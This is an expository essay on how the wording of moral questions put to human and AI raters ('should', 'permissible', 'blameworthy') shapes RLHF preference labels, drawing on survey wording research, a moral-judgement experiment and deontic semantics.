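# How the wording of questions to raters shapes the moral data used to train AI

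## How moral questions to raters become training data

Developers build an AI assistant in two broad stages. They first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Then, in post-training, they adjust the model towards the behaviour they want. They rely partly on people for this stage because nobody can write down in full what makes a reply good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the main method, calls people's preferences a "proxy signal" for what makes a reply good. A rater is someone the developer pays or recruits to judge a case or an AI output. The rater's recorded answer is called a label once it enters the training data. Many labels concern morals, such as whether a reply does harm or which of two courses of action an agent ought to take.

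Each label is a rater's answer to a particular question, and the wording of that question varies considerably between projects. "What should the AI do?", "Is it permissible?" and "How much blame does it deserve?" all sound like requests for a moral opinion. If raters answer them differently for the same case, whoever writes the rating form has some influence over how the finished model behaves, probably without meaning to.

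### From the question to the trained model

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an AI assistant to write a job reference for a former employee that hides the employee's dismissal for theft. The assistant can (A) write the letter as asked, (B) raise the concern and offer an accurate letter, or (C) refuse. To learn what people think of these replies, the developer shows them to raters, usually two at a time.

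Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early and detailed account of the procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers who wanted help with something chose the "more helpful and honest" reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and chose the "more harmful" one. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same reply only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

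Little of the rater's opinion then reaches the training data. The form let workers state how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest as equal, so each label recorded only which reply was better. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains on such data also reduces it to a better and a worse reply, and stores any ratings separately. Such labels include neither the rater's reasons nor the question the rater was asked. Anthropic did at least collect its "helpful" and "harmful" answers as separate datasets, though it later trained on a mixture of the two.

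Raters disagree, so someone has to combine their labels. The simplest rule is a majority vote, followed by an average, but either requires smaller decisions, such as how to count neutral answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used ten raters per scenario and let them answer "neutral". About 7% of answers were neutral, and each counted as half a vote for each action. Developers can also skip the vote and feed every comparison, including contradictory ones, into a reward model, a separate model that averages over raters' disagreements as it learns to predict their labels.

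The usual form of the prediction comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two replies, given the user's request. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose that 80 of 100 raters prefer the accurate letter (B) to the letter as asked (A). Then σ(r_A − r_B) should be 0.2, which puts A's score about 1.4 points below B's.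 If a different question had split the same raters 60 to 40, the gap would be about 0.4.

Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so no point on the scale marks where acceptable replies end and unacceptable ones begin. A rater who answers "Is it permissible?" draws that line, but comparisons don't record it. The single score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's culture with what Lambert describes as "whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward". Developers don't have to pool all raters into one score, however. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry-type model to estimate separate preferences for each of 2,387 people from a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons.

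Raters take no part in the last step, fine-tuning. The assistant writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset and another 369,000 written by a language model, and subtracted a very small penalty from the score as the assistant drifted from its starting point. Any slant in the labels can pass into the scores and from there into behaviour on requests that no rater saw. In the Anthropic team's data, for example, red-teaming workers had picked the more harmful reply, so the assistant learned what to avoid but got little guidance on how to answer a harmful request well. Labels of that kind on the job reference would separate (A) from (C) but give little reason to prefer (B).

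A language model can produce labels in place of a person, as an AI rater. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but took its harmlessness labels from an AI rater that worked from a constitution, a written document of principles. Someone still has to word the AI rater's question. One prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) ends "Is the RESPONSE harmful, reply in YES or NO". Constitutions have since grown into long public documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles towards which the company trains its models, and Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at the values in that constitution. Anthropic also uses human labels, and Stanford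 CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and synthetic data among the company's data sources. Human judgements can also influence an AI rater's. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers had a model rank replies by the Model Spec and found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They noted that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

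### The questions raters have had to answer

There is no standard moral question to ask raters. Some datasets of moral labels are used to train models and others to test them, but in both cases the label is the answer the model is expected to give.

Several projects have asked raters which action is better without specifying in what respect. For MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked three raters "Is action 1 clearly preferred over action 2?" and removed unclear cases by majority vote, which left 687. The question does not specify whose preference is meant. All three raters agreed about 90% of the time, but on easy cases, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, where almost any wording would probably have produced agreement. The 550 raters for *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions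 in LLMs* also picked the "preferable" action. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, three annotators decided which of two options "should be followed" in each of 100 dilemmas. "Should" is a deontic modal, a word that expresses what is required or allowed, and a person can prefer an option without thinking that anyone should take it.

Raters can also give reasons for their rankings. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four replies to each prompt and then rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, participants favoured both the criterion calling for a clear moral objection and the one calling for a "neutral, non-judgmental tone". To score a reply, the researchers multiplied each criterion's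 average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, added up the results for the criteria the reply met, and divided by the highest achievable total. They acknowledge that combining the ratings differently would produce other scores.

When a question is about acceptability or wrongness, raters judge each act on its own. For *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed raters a picture with a described action and asked "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?", on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged three ratings per action, then turned the averages into comparisons wherever two actions under the same picture differed by at least a point. The rating software could also influence the scores, because it prompted raters to confirm any score a point or more away from a model's guess. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) largely keeps the labels of ETHICS,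 a 2021 benchmark. Its raters judge whether an action is "morally wrong" and, if they think so, choose their reasons from ten principles that include harm, justice and gratitude.

Some labels combine two questions. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, a collection of 155,000 social norms, sorted behaviour into "expected", "okay" and "unexpected". They defined expected behaviour as "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", which combines a moral demand with a forecast. If most drivers on an empty motorway go a little over the limit, speeding there is both likely and forbidden, and a rater cannot use the definitions to decide between the labels. Ziems and colleagues wanted to describe social life, not reach ethical verdicts, but a developer who reuses their labels as moral data will be mixing duty with probability. Unlike in most rating work, raters received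 a behaviour and supplied the circumstances that would make it expected, okay or unexpected.

According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), raters for the Moral Integrity Corpus of 2022 gave each chatbot reply a "rule of thumb", which joined an action to a judgement such as "you should" or "it is bad to". They then recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule. *Steerable Pluralism* converts these answers into −1, 0 or +1 for each moral value at stake, so the scores no longer show whether a rule used "you should" or "it is bad to".

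None of these projects asked raters how much blame an agent deserves. The closest material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they are "the asshole". *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collects 22,451 such posts from the second half of 2024 and records each commenter's verdict as a judgement of "moral acceptability". This treats a verdict on a person as a judgement of an act, which is harmless only if people answer both questions the same way.

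### Question wording and item wording

Comparing these datasets cannot isolate the effect of the question, because their cases, raters and scales also differ. Question wording means the words that ask for the judgement, such as "should", "permissible" or "blame", while item wording means the words that describe the case or reply being judged. Replacing a mention of theft in the user's request with "a disputed shortfall in the till" changes the item. Replacing "Should the assistant write the letter?" with "Is it permissible for the assistant to write the letter?" on the rater's form changes only the question.

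Many studies of wording in moral judgement vary only the description of the case, not the question asked about it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, takes scenarios from MoralChoice, keeps those where raters agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the relevant moral rule, and examines how changes of context affect a language model's judgement. Even large effects in such studies are weak evidence about how the wording of a question affects answers.

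*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes much closer, because it holds the dilemma fixed. It uses 48 versions of a rating request, which combine three moral words ("acceptable", "right", "should"), four numerical scales, two scale directions, and two targets (the action or its opposite). Because every combination is included, researchers can separate the effect of "should" from that of, say, a scale that runs to 100. The respondents are language models, though, so the design does not by itself show how people react.

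Scherrer and colleagues asked human raters and language models different questions. The raters judged whether one action was "clearly preferred". The 28 models answered "Which of the following would you do?" in two of the three prompt templates, and "Do you prefer" one action over the other in the third. When a model's answer differed from the human label, the cause could be the change of respondent, the change of question, or both.

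### Three questions about one letter

For the job reference, the first question might be "What should the assistant do: (A), (B) or (C)?" The second might be "Is it permissible for the assistant to do (A)?", repeated for (B) and (C). The third might be "How much blame does the assistant deserve for doing (A), from 0 to 10?", also repeated for (B) and (C).

A rater with one settled opinion would still produce different training data from each question. Suppose a rater thinks the accurate letter (B) is best, a refusal (C) is tolerable and the letter as asked (A) is wrong. The rater would answer the "should" question with (B), which ranks (B) above the other two but doesn't order them. On the "permissible" question, the rater would say yes to (B) and (C) and no to (A), which doesn't separate (B) from (C). Blame scores of 0 for (B), 1 for (C) and 6 for (A) would put all three in order.

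The wording may also change the answers themselves. Raters might say no to (A) more readily when the form uses "should" than when it uses "permissible", while still thinking (A) the worst of the three. This would be a threshold shift, in which people become more or less willing to say yes but rank the cases in the same order. Or a rater might call (A) the worst act but blame the user, who asked for the deception, and so blame the assistant more for the unhelpful refusal in (C). That would swap (A) and (C) in the ranking, and a reward model trained on the blame scores would score the deceptive letter above the refusal.

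There are four competing views of what such differences mean. The single-judgement view is that "should", "permissible" and "blame" all measure one underlying moral judgement, and that the differences are noise or shifts of threshold. The distinct-judgements view is that the words measure different judgements, so a label for one cannot replace a label for another. The constructed-preference view is that raters often have no answer until they read the question, and then form one from whatever its wording brings to mind. The role view is that the right question depends on whether the developer wants raters to advise the assistant, set limits for it or hold someone to account.

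## The view that different words measure one moral judgement

On the single-judgement view, a rater may call the misleading job reference "wrong" but not "forbidden" simply because "forbidden" sounds harsher and people need to disapprove more strongly before they agree to it. The best evidence comes from opinion surveys, where researchers have swapped single words in questions since the 1940s.

### Forbidding and not allowing

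In 1941 the survey researcher Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half of an American sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Although forbidding a speech and not allowing it are the same thing, 75% of the first half would not allow the speeches and only 54% of the second would forbid them, according to Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?* Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give the figures as 62% and 46%, presumably because they count people who had no opinion.

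Klein and colleagues also repeated the experiment in 36 samples from the US and elsewhere, with 6,344 participants. The gap was statistically significant and in Rugg's direction in 97% of the samples. Results on other topics have been less consistent. In a 1989 US survey that Frankovic cites, 32% said the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% said it should forbid them. But in the same year's survey, 35% would not allow a speech by an "admitted communist" and 34% would forbid it, which is no real difference.

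Bregje Holleman, a Dutch linguist, pooled all the forbid/allow research since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999). People answered "no" to "forbid" questions more often than they answered "yes" to "allow" questions. The average effect was quite large, but it varied enormously, partly with the complexity of the issue. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, note that it varies enough for some studies to find the opposite effect.

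The usual explanation comes from the survey researchers Schuman and Presser. They thought that "forbid" "sounds harsher and may therefore be more difficult to endorse" (quoted in Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016, *Positive vs. Negative*), and that "allow" can seem to encourage the behaviour. This leaves open whether the harsher word changes people's attitudes or only their answers.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, used correlations to test whether "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude. If they do, a person's answers to the two kinds of question should correlate perfectly after correcting for random error, even if one set sits higher on the scale. Statisticians call such questions congeneric, and the "forbid" and "allow" questions were congeneric in both of Holleman's experiments, one on environmental issues and the other on ethnic groups.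 Holleman concluded that people hold similar attitudes whichever verb they read but translate them differently into answers.

Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, then modelled the translation. They fitted their model to the answers and reaction times for the "allow" questions in a questionnaire on medical and ethical issues, then used it to predict the "forbid" data. The model could predict these data if people needed to pass a higher threshold before saying yes to "forbid". This is stronger support than a good fit to known data would be, because the model had to predict reaction times as well as answers.

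In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman reports ten experiments on what people take the answers to "allow" and "forbid" questions to mean. Extreme connotations explained only part of the gap between the two. The answers to "allow" questions also had vaguer meanings, which made "allow" a less consistent measure of the same attitude. "Permissible" is close in meaning to "allowed", so a rating form that uses it may collect noisier labels for the same reason.

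### One attitude and several cutoffs

The single-judgement view can be put as a simple model. Let θ (theta) be how strongly a person disapproves of an act, and let τ (tau) be a cutoff that depends on the wording. The person agrees with the condemning answer when θ is greater than τ:

P(yes) = P(θ > τ)

Suppose that raters' disapproval of the misleading letter follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the cutoff for answering yes is 0 for "Is it wrong?" and 0.5 for "Is it blameworthy?", 50% of raters will call the letter wrong and 31% will call it blameworthy. The labels differ because 19% of raters disapprove enough to say yes to the first question but not the second, even though each rater's attitude to the letter is the same for both.

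The same arithmetic fits Rugg's result. If attitudes to speeches against democracy were normally distributed, 75% and 54% would correspond to cutoffs of −0.67 for "not allow" and −0.10 for "forbid", a shift of 0.57 standard deviations. The 21% of people between the cutoffs would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them. In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz (1986) argue from four experiments with 1,008 German adults that the asymmetry comes from indifferent respondents, who endorse neither verb.

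If the cutoff depends only on the word, a rater who disapproves more of the misleading letter than of a refusal will never call the refusal blameworthy and the letter blameless. A developer could then measure how much the cutoff shifts between two questions and correct for it, or avoid the shift by having raters compare two replies.

A change in cutoff can reverse the order of two replies ranked by the percentage of raters who condemn them, though it can't reverse any individual rater's ranking. Suppose 40 of 100 raters object strongly to reply X (θ = 2) and the other 60 don't object at all (θ = −2), while 70 object mildly to reply Y (θ = 0.3) and 30 don't (θ = −1). If a question sets the cutoff at 0, 40% condemn X and 70% condemn Y. If another sets it at 0.5, 40% still condemn X but nobody condemns Y. A developer who ranked the replies by these percentages would get opposite orders from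 the two questions, although no rater's attitudes had changed. A reversal in the percentages therefore doesn't refute the single-judgement view, but a pure threshold shift can still do harm.

The 1989 survey is harder to reconcile with the model. If attitudes were normally distributed, replacing "not allow" with "forbid" moved the cutoff by about 0.41 standard deviations for interracial marriage but only 0.03 for the communist speaker. Under the model, the same change of verb should have produced the same shift. A defender can answer that opinions on communists were polarised, so hardly anyone's attitude lay between the two cutoffs and moving the cutoff changed few answers. That may well be right, but it needs separate evidence about how attitudes were distributed, because otherwise a defender could explain any result by choosing a convenient distribution.

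Holleman and colleagues found the same irregularity in a much larger experiment, with 31,112 users. They varied the wording of an online tool that matched voters to parties in the 2014 elections in Utrecht. Some users read, for example, that the most polluting cars should be "allowed" in the city centre, and others that they should be "banned" from it. Across six such pairs, users were slightly more favourable to the thing in question under the negative wording, averaging 3.08 on a five-point scale compared with 3.03. But Holleman and colleagues estimated that the effect for 80% of such questions would fall between −0.59 and +0.69 points. The cutoff can therefore move in either direction, depending on the issue as well as the word.

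The view gets some support from which users the wording affected. The difference was moderate among those with the least education and political interest (0.39 standard deviations) and close to zero among those with the most (0.06). One reading is that people with settled opinions give much the same answer however the question is worded. But Holleman and colleagues note that earlier studies linked the forbid/allow asymmetry to weak attitudes about as often as they found no link, and a few found larger effects among people with more intense attitudes.

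### Four adjectives and fifteen cases

Surveys on speeches and polluting cars ask what the law should be, whereas raters usually judge what somebody did. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) ran the most direct test of the single-judgement view for judgements about actions. They ran it because some researchers in psychology asked whether an act was "wrong", others whether it was "inappropriate", "forbidden" or deserving of blame, and nobody knew whether the results could be compared.

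They recruited 845 Americans online, paid them $3 each and kept 740 after removing people who dropped out early or answered suspiciously. Everyone read 15 short cases in six blocks:

| Block | Cases |
|---|---|
| Trolley | Killing one person to save five, by diverting a train (two versions) or by pushing a man in front of it |
| Victimless | Incest between siblings, cannibalism, sex with an animal |
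| Harm and offence | Keeping money from a lost wallet, sex in public |
| Deceit | Lying, leaving out the truth |
| Moral luck | A drunk driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, narrowly misses one, or meets nobody |
| Disgust | Eating strange food messily, in private or in public |

After each case, participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). O'Hara and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the four adjectives, with or without "morally" in front, for all 15 cases. They also used two orders of cases within the blocks, which made 16 groups.

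The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The differences were statistically significant, but the choice of adjective accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings (generalized eta-squared = .019). Adding "morally" made people slightly more lenient (5.57 compared with 5.76). By comparison, the order of the three trolley cases accounted for about 8% of the variation in the trolley block. People were more lenient towards all three when the case of a diverted train came first.

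Ratings depended far more on the case than on the wording. Across the 16 groups, average ratings ranged from 6.9 to 7.8 for the drunk driver who killed a pedestrian, and from 2.4 to 4.5 for the plain case of diverting the train. The analysis of all 15 cases found no significant sign that the adjectives changed the pattern of ratings from case to case. The single-judgement view predicts this, since a change of cutoff should move every case in the same direction.

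When O'Hara and colleagues analysed each block separately, the effect of wording varied. They found none for harm and offence, deceit or moral luck. In the victimless block, "blameworthy" averaged 5.60, and the other three adjectives between 6.17 and 6.31. In the disgust block, "wrong" and "inappropriate" averaged 4.00 and 4.10, while "forbidden" and "blameworthy" averaged 3.41 and 3.42. Within each of these two blocks, all four averages were on the same side of 5, the middle of the scale. People tended to rate incest as more wrong than blameworthy, but they didn't rate it as wrong and blameless.

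The trolley cases fit the view least well. People normally judge pushing the man much more harshly than diverting the train. But when the diverting case came first, participants who rated "blameworthy" without "morally" showed no significant difference between the three cases. Their average for pushing was 3.98, compared with 5.53 in the matching group that rated "wrong", while their average for diverting was slightly higher (3.30 compared with 2.98). A single change of cutoff can't make people more lenient about one act and harsher about another. However, the "blameworthy" group still rated pushing more harshly than diverting, and it had fewer than 40 people, so the result could be due to chance.

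O'Hara and colleagues concluded that studies using different moral words "can legitimately be compared". They also advised researchers not to treat wrongness and blameworthiness as interchangeable, which is slightly at odds with their main conclusion. The psychologists Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal have since disputed that conclusion.

### What the view has to answer

The gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy" was 0.36 points, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Psychologists comparing averages can tolerate a gap that small, but it may be a problem for a developer who collects yes/no labels. Under the threshold model, it would turn a case that 52% of raters call wrong into one that 46% call blameworthy, which would flip the majority label. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because a large sample tends to average out individual errors but not a shift that all raters share.

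In O'Hara and colleagues' own data, some averages for individual cases also crossed the midpoint of 5. Messy eating in public averaged 4.44 with "morally" and 5.52 without it. Among people who rated cannibalism without "morally", "wrong" averaged above 5 and "blameworthy" below 5 in both orders of presentation. The cannibalism differences could be due to chance, since a typical group had about 46 people. But the claim that wording never moves a judgement across the midpoint holds only for the block averages.

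Defenders of this view can reply that labels flip only where raters are almost evenly split, and that a bare "yes" or "no" summarises those cases poorly anyway. A developer can record 52% and 46% instead of two opposite verdicts, and can also put both questions to a few hundred people, measure the shift and subtract it. The subtraction works if the shift is about the same for every case, which is doubtful. "Wrong" and "forbidden" had identical averages in the victimless block, which included incest and cannibalism, but differed by 0.59 points in the disgust block, which included messy eating. A correction based on the first block would have missed the gap in the second.

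The experiment's design may also have hidden larger effects. Every participant went through the six blocks in the same order, from trolleys to disgust, and O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that judging such varied cases in a fixed order may have biased the results towards finding no effect. After a dozen acts, a person may be rating how bad each one is compared with the others, with little thought for the adjective. If that were the main problem, the effect of the adjective should have faded as the experiment went on, but it was slightly larger in the disgust block, which came last, than in the victimless block, which came second.

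A harder problem is that similar averages don't establish a common attitude. Each participant used only one adjective, so the experiment can't show whether the people who find an act most wrong also find it most blameworthy. Holleman's correlations provide that kind of evidence, but only for "forbid" and "allow", two verbs about what the law should do. The best evidence of a shared attitude therefore comes from a different literature than the best evidence on moral words. Combining them to support the single-judgement view is reasonable, but neither set of studies tested that inference directly.

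Some words also seem to affect people's reasons for an answer, not just their cutoff for giving it. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a person who is against all religion should be "allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak". Approval was 65.8% for the first wording and 71.7% for the second. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in only five, including the US. People in those five countries attach particular importance to freedom. The word "freedom" apparently reminded them of something they valued, which gave them a reason to say yes.

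Rugg had explained the original result similarly. According to Macmillan's textbook feature *It Depends How You Ask*, he thought that "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". A defender of the one-judgement view can reply that Holleman's correlations count against this reading of "forbid". They can also reply that "the freedom" adds an idea to the question, whereas replacing "wrong" with "inappropriate" only swaps one verdict for another. The reply is less convincing for "blameworthy", which directs attention to the person who acted.

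Finally, O'Hara and colleagues tested neither "should" nor "permissible", and they didn't ask how much blame anyone deserved. All four of their adjectives condemn an act that someone has already carried out. They thought it unlikely that people would treat these four words alike and then respond very differently to a related one, but they left comparison with judgements of what "should be done or would be best" to later work. The missing results for "permissible" can't safely be inferred from those for "forbidden", its apparent opposite, because in the forbid/allow experiments the answers to two apparent opposites were not mirror images.

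## What "should", "permissible" and "blame" ask for

A rater can consistently believe that the assistant should offer an accurate reference (B) and that it may refuse to write one (C), just as someone can tell a colleague "you can skip the meeting, but you ought to go". On the distinct-judgements view, many labels differ because raters who read different words answer different questions, and all their answers can be correct. The case for this view rests partly on psychology and partly on what the words mean, which linguists and philosophers have worked out in some detail.

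### Facts, standards and the best possibilities

Most linguists who study these words build on Angelika Kratzer's work. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (1977), she argued that the meaning of such words depends on a background, which speakers often leave unstated. "The assistant must refuse" is short for something like "in view of the company's rules, the assistant must refuse". In this first version of her theory, "must" meant that the refusal follows logically from the background, and "can" meant that the refusal is compatible with it.

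A single background is not enough. The encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* describes a city that bans double parking and fines anyone who does it. Robin has double-parked, so Robin must pay a fine. But if everyone obeyed the bylaws, nobody would double-park or pay a fine, so the fine doesn't follow from imagining perfect obedience. We have to separate the facts about what Robin did from the standard for judging what happens next.

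Kratzer's later account does this, and Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, presents it as the standard one in linguistics. It has four steps:

1. Take the relevant facts, and keep only the possible worlds (complete ways things could go) that fit them. Linguists call these facts the modal base.
2. Rank those worlds by a standard, called the ordering source, which is a list of things that would ideally be true. One world is at least as good as another if it meets every item on the list that the other meets.
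3. Pick out the best worlds, meaning those that no other remaining world beats.
4. "Must" is true of an act that happens in all the best worlds, and "may" is true of an act that happens in at least one of them.

In the job reference case, the facts are that the user dismissed the employee for theft, wants a letter that hides this, and will get one of three replies. Suppose the only item on the list is that the assistant doesn't help deceive the new employer. The accurate letter (B) and the refusal (C) meet this requirement, but the letter the user asked for (A) doesn't. The assistant must therefore avoid (A) and may choose (B) or (C).

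If the list has a second item, that the user gets a usable letter, then (B) meets both items, (A) meets only the second and (C) only the first. (B) is now the best option, so the assistant must offer the accurate letter and may not refuse. The facts are the same, and many raters would agree with both items. The answer changed because helpfulness is now a requirement, on a par with honesty.

### From "must" to "should" to "may"

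"Must" seems too strong for the second result, and most English speakers would probably say that the assistant *should* offer the accurate letter. The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou (2008) distinguish strong necessity, which "must" and "have to" express, from weak necessity, which "should" and "ought" express. In one of their tests, which Kaufmann cites, "Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated, but she doesn't have to" sounds fine, whereas "Mary has to get her cat vaccinated, but it's not that she ought to" sounds wrong. Von Fintel and Iatridou propose that weak necessity uses a second ranking to choose among the worlds that rank highest on the first. If the first ranking is by honesty and the second by usefulness, (B) and (C) tie for best on the first, and (B) ranks above (C) on the second.

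The philosopher McNamara, in *Must I Do What I Ought?*, arrives at nearly the same structure from ethics. In any situation some worlds are acceptable, and some of the acceptable ones are better than others. Where p is an act:

- Must p: p happens in every acceptable world.
- Should p: p happens in all the best acceptable worlds.
- May p: p happens in at least one acceptable world.

"Must" then implies "should", because an act that happens in every acceptable world also happens in the best of them. "Should" implies "may", because an act that happens in all the best acceptable worlds happens in some acceptable world, as long as there is at least one best acceptable world. This second implication is the should-implies-permissible principle.

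Neither link holds in reverse. McNamara imagines two colleagues driving to work, with a choice of two exits. If the second exit is slower but will still get them there on time, the driver ought to take the first and can take the second. If a bridge on the second route is closed, the driver must take the first. A passenger who knows about the bridge and says only "you ought to turn here" has said something true but misleading, because "ought" suggests that the other route would also work.

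That suggestion holds only if the speaker could have said "must" and chose not to. A rater who ticks "yes" to "Should the assistant refuse?" has made no such choice, so the label doesn't distinguish raters who think refusal is compulsory from those who think it is merely the best option.

"Permissible" and "required" are duals, meaning that an act is permissible exactly when avoiding it isn't required, and required exactly when omitting it isn't permissible. Philosophers have often assumed that "ought" can replace "required" here, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls "dubious yet pervasive". On that assumption, "you can skip the meeting" would mean "it is not the case that you ought to attend", and adding "but you ought to attend" would be a contradiction.

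A developer reusing labels can therefore infer "yes, it's permissible" from "yes, it should", and "no, it shouldn't" from "no, it isn't permissible", but not the reverse. A "no" to "Should the assistant refuse?" doesn't show whether refusal is permissible. It is also ambiguous, since the rater may mean that refusal isn't the best option or that the assistant ought to avoid it.

Even the valid conversions assume that the standard and the facts stay the same. A rater who takes "should" to be about the user's interests and "permissible" to be about the law can consistently say that the assistant should do something impermissible. A rater given only bad options may also say that the assistant "should" choose the least bad one and still consider it unacceptable. Some respondents do break the principle that "should" implies "permissible", but for these reasons they are not necessarily confused.

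### Doing more than duty requires

The gap between "should" and "must" leaves room for acts that are good but not required, which philosophers call supererogatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern debate began in 1958, when J. O. Urmson argued that the usual division of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited had no proper place for acts like a soldier jumping on a grenade to save others.

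McNamara's ranking provides that place. An act goes beyond the call of duty if it is permissible but someone who did only the acceptable minimum would not do it. An act is "permissibly suboptimal" if it is acceptable but the agent should do something else. If honesty is required and usefulness is a bonus, refusing (C) is the acceptable minimum and is permissibly suboptimal, while the accurate letter (B) goes beyond the call. The label "permissible" applies to both, so it doesn't record that difference.

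The grenade example also shows a problem with defining "should" by what is best. If jumping on the grenade is the best thing the soldier can do, then by this definition the soldier should jump, but many people would hesitate to say so. Perhaps they take the soldier's sacrifice into account when ranking the options, or perhaps they sometimes use "should" for what is merely good enough. The encyclopedia's entry describes a debate about whether an act must involve some sacrifice by the agent to count as supererogatory. Giving extra help presumably involves little or no sacrifice for an AI assistant, so some raters may see help as required from an AI that they would see as generous from a person.

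### The standard that the question leaves out

Kaufmann points out that the possible standards have no natural limit. "Must" can express what Connecticut law, Massachusetts law, or a friend's house rules require. Speakers can name the standard with a phrase such as "in view of what you want", but they often don't.

The correct answer to "What should the assistant do?" depends on the standard the rater has in mind. The assistant should write the letter as asked (A) if the standard is the user's wishes, refuse (C) if it is a company policy against writing references, and offer the accurate letter (B) if it is honesty first and usefulness second. Two raters who give opposite answers may therefore have no moral disagreement, and a majority vote among such raters would count how many had each standard in mind.

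Adding "morally" to the question narrows the standards a rater might apply. In the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues, adding the word changed average ratings only slightly, which suggests that most participants were already thinking of morality. But their cases included incest and drunk driving, which bring moral standards to mind without the word. Requests to a commercial AI product also bring to mind the product's rules and the customer's wishes, so the word may matter more there.

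Some words restrict the standard by themselves. Kaufmann notes that the German verb *dürfen* ("may") expresses only permission under rules in affirmative sentences. In negative sentences, it can also mean that an action, such as getting off the train at the wrong stop, would defeat a goal. English "permissible" seems similarly restricted to permission under rules, while "should" applies easily to both rules and goals. If so, replacing "should" with "permissible" changes both the strength of the claim and the standard that raters are likely to apply, and translating the question may change the standard again.

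Naming a document as the standard doesn't fully settle the matter either. Kaufmann discusses an objection from the linguist Nauze, who observed that laws contain modal words themselves. For example, a Dutch statute states that "It is forbidden to sell tobacco products to persons under 16". Someone has to work out what the world would look like if people complied before that sentence can be used to rank anything. The same applies to sentences with modal words in an AI company's constitution.

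An unqualified "should" leaves the rater to decide which facts to judge by, as well as which standard to apply. Suppose the user never told the assistant about the theft. The assistant shouldn't write the glowing letter given what actually happened, but writing it was fine given what the assistant had been told.

### Two readings of "the assistant should refuse"

Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, describes Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, job and health insurance and now needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there were any justice, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if Larry asked for advice about what he ought to do, nobody would tell him that he ought to win the lottery.

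Schroeder concludes that "ought" has two senses. The evaluative sense describes how things would ideally be. The deliberative sense relates an agent to an action and is the one that matters for advice. Knowing what they ought to do in this sense settles the agent's question of what to do. The action must also be in the agent's power, and others can hold the agent accountable for not doing it.

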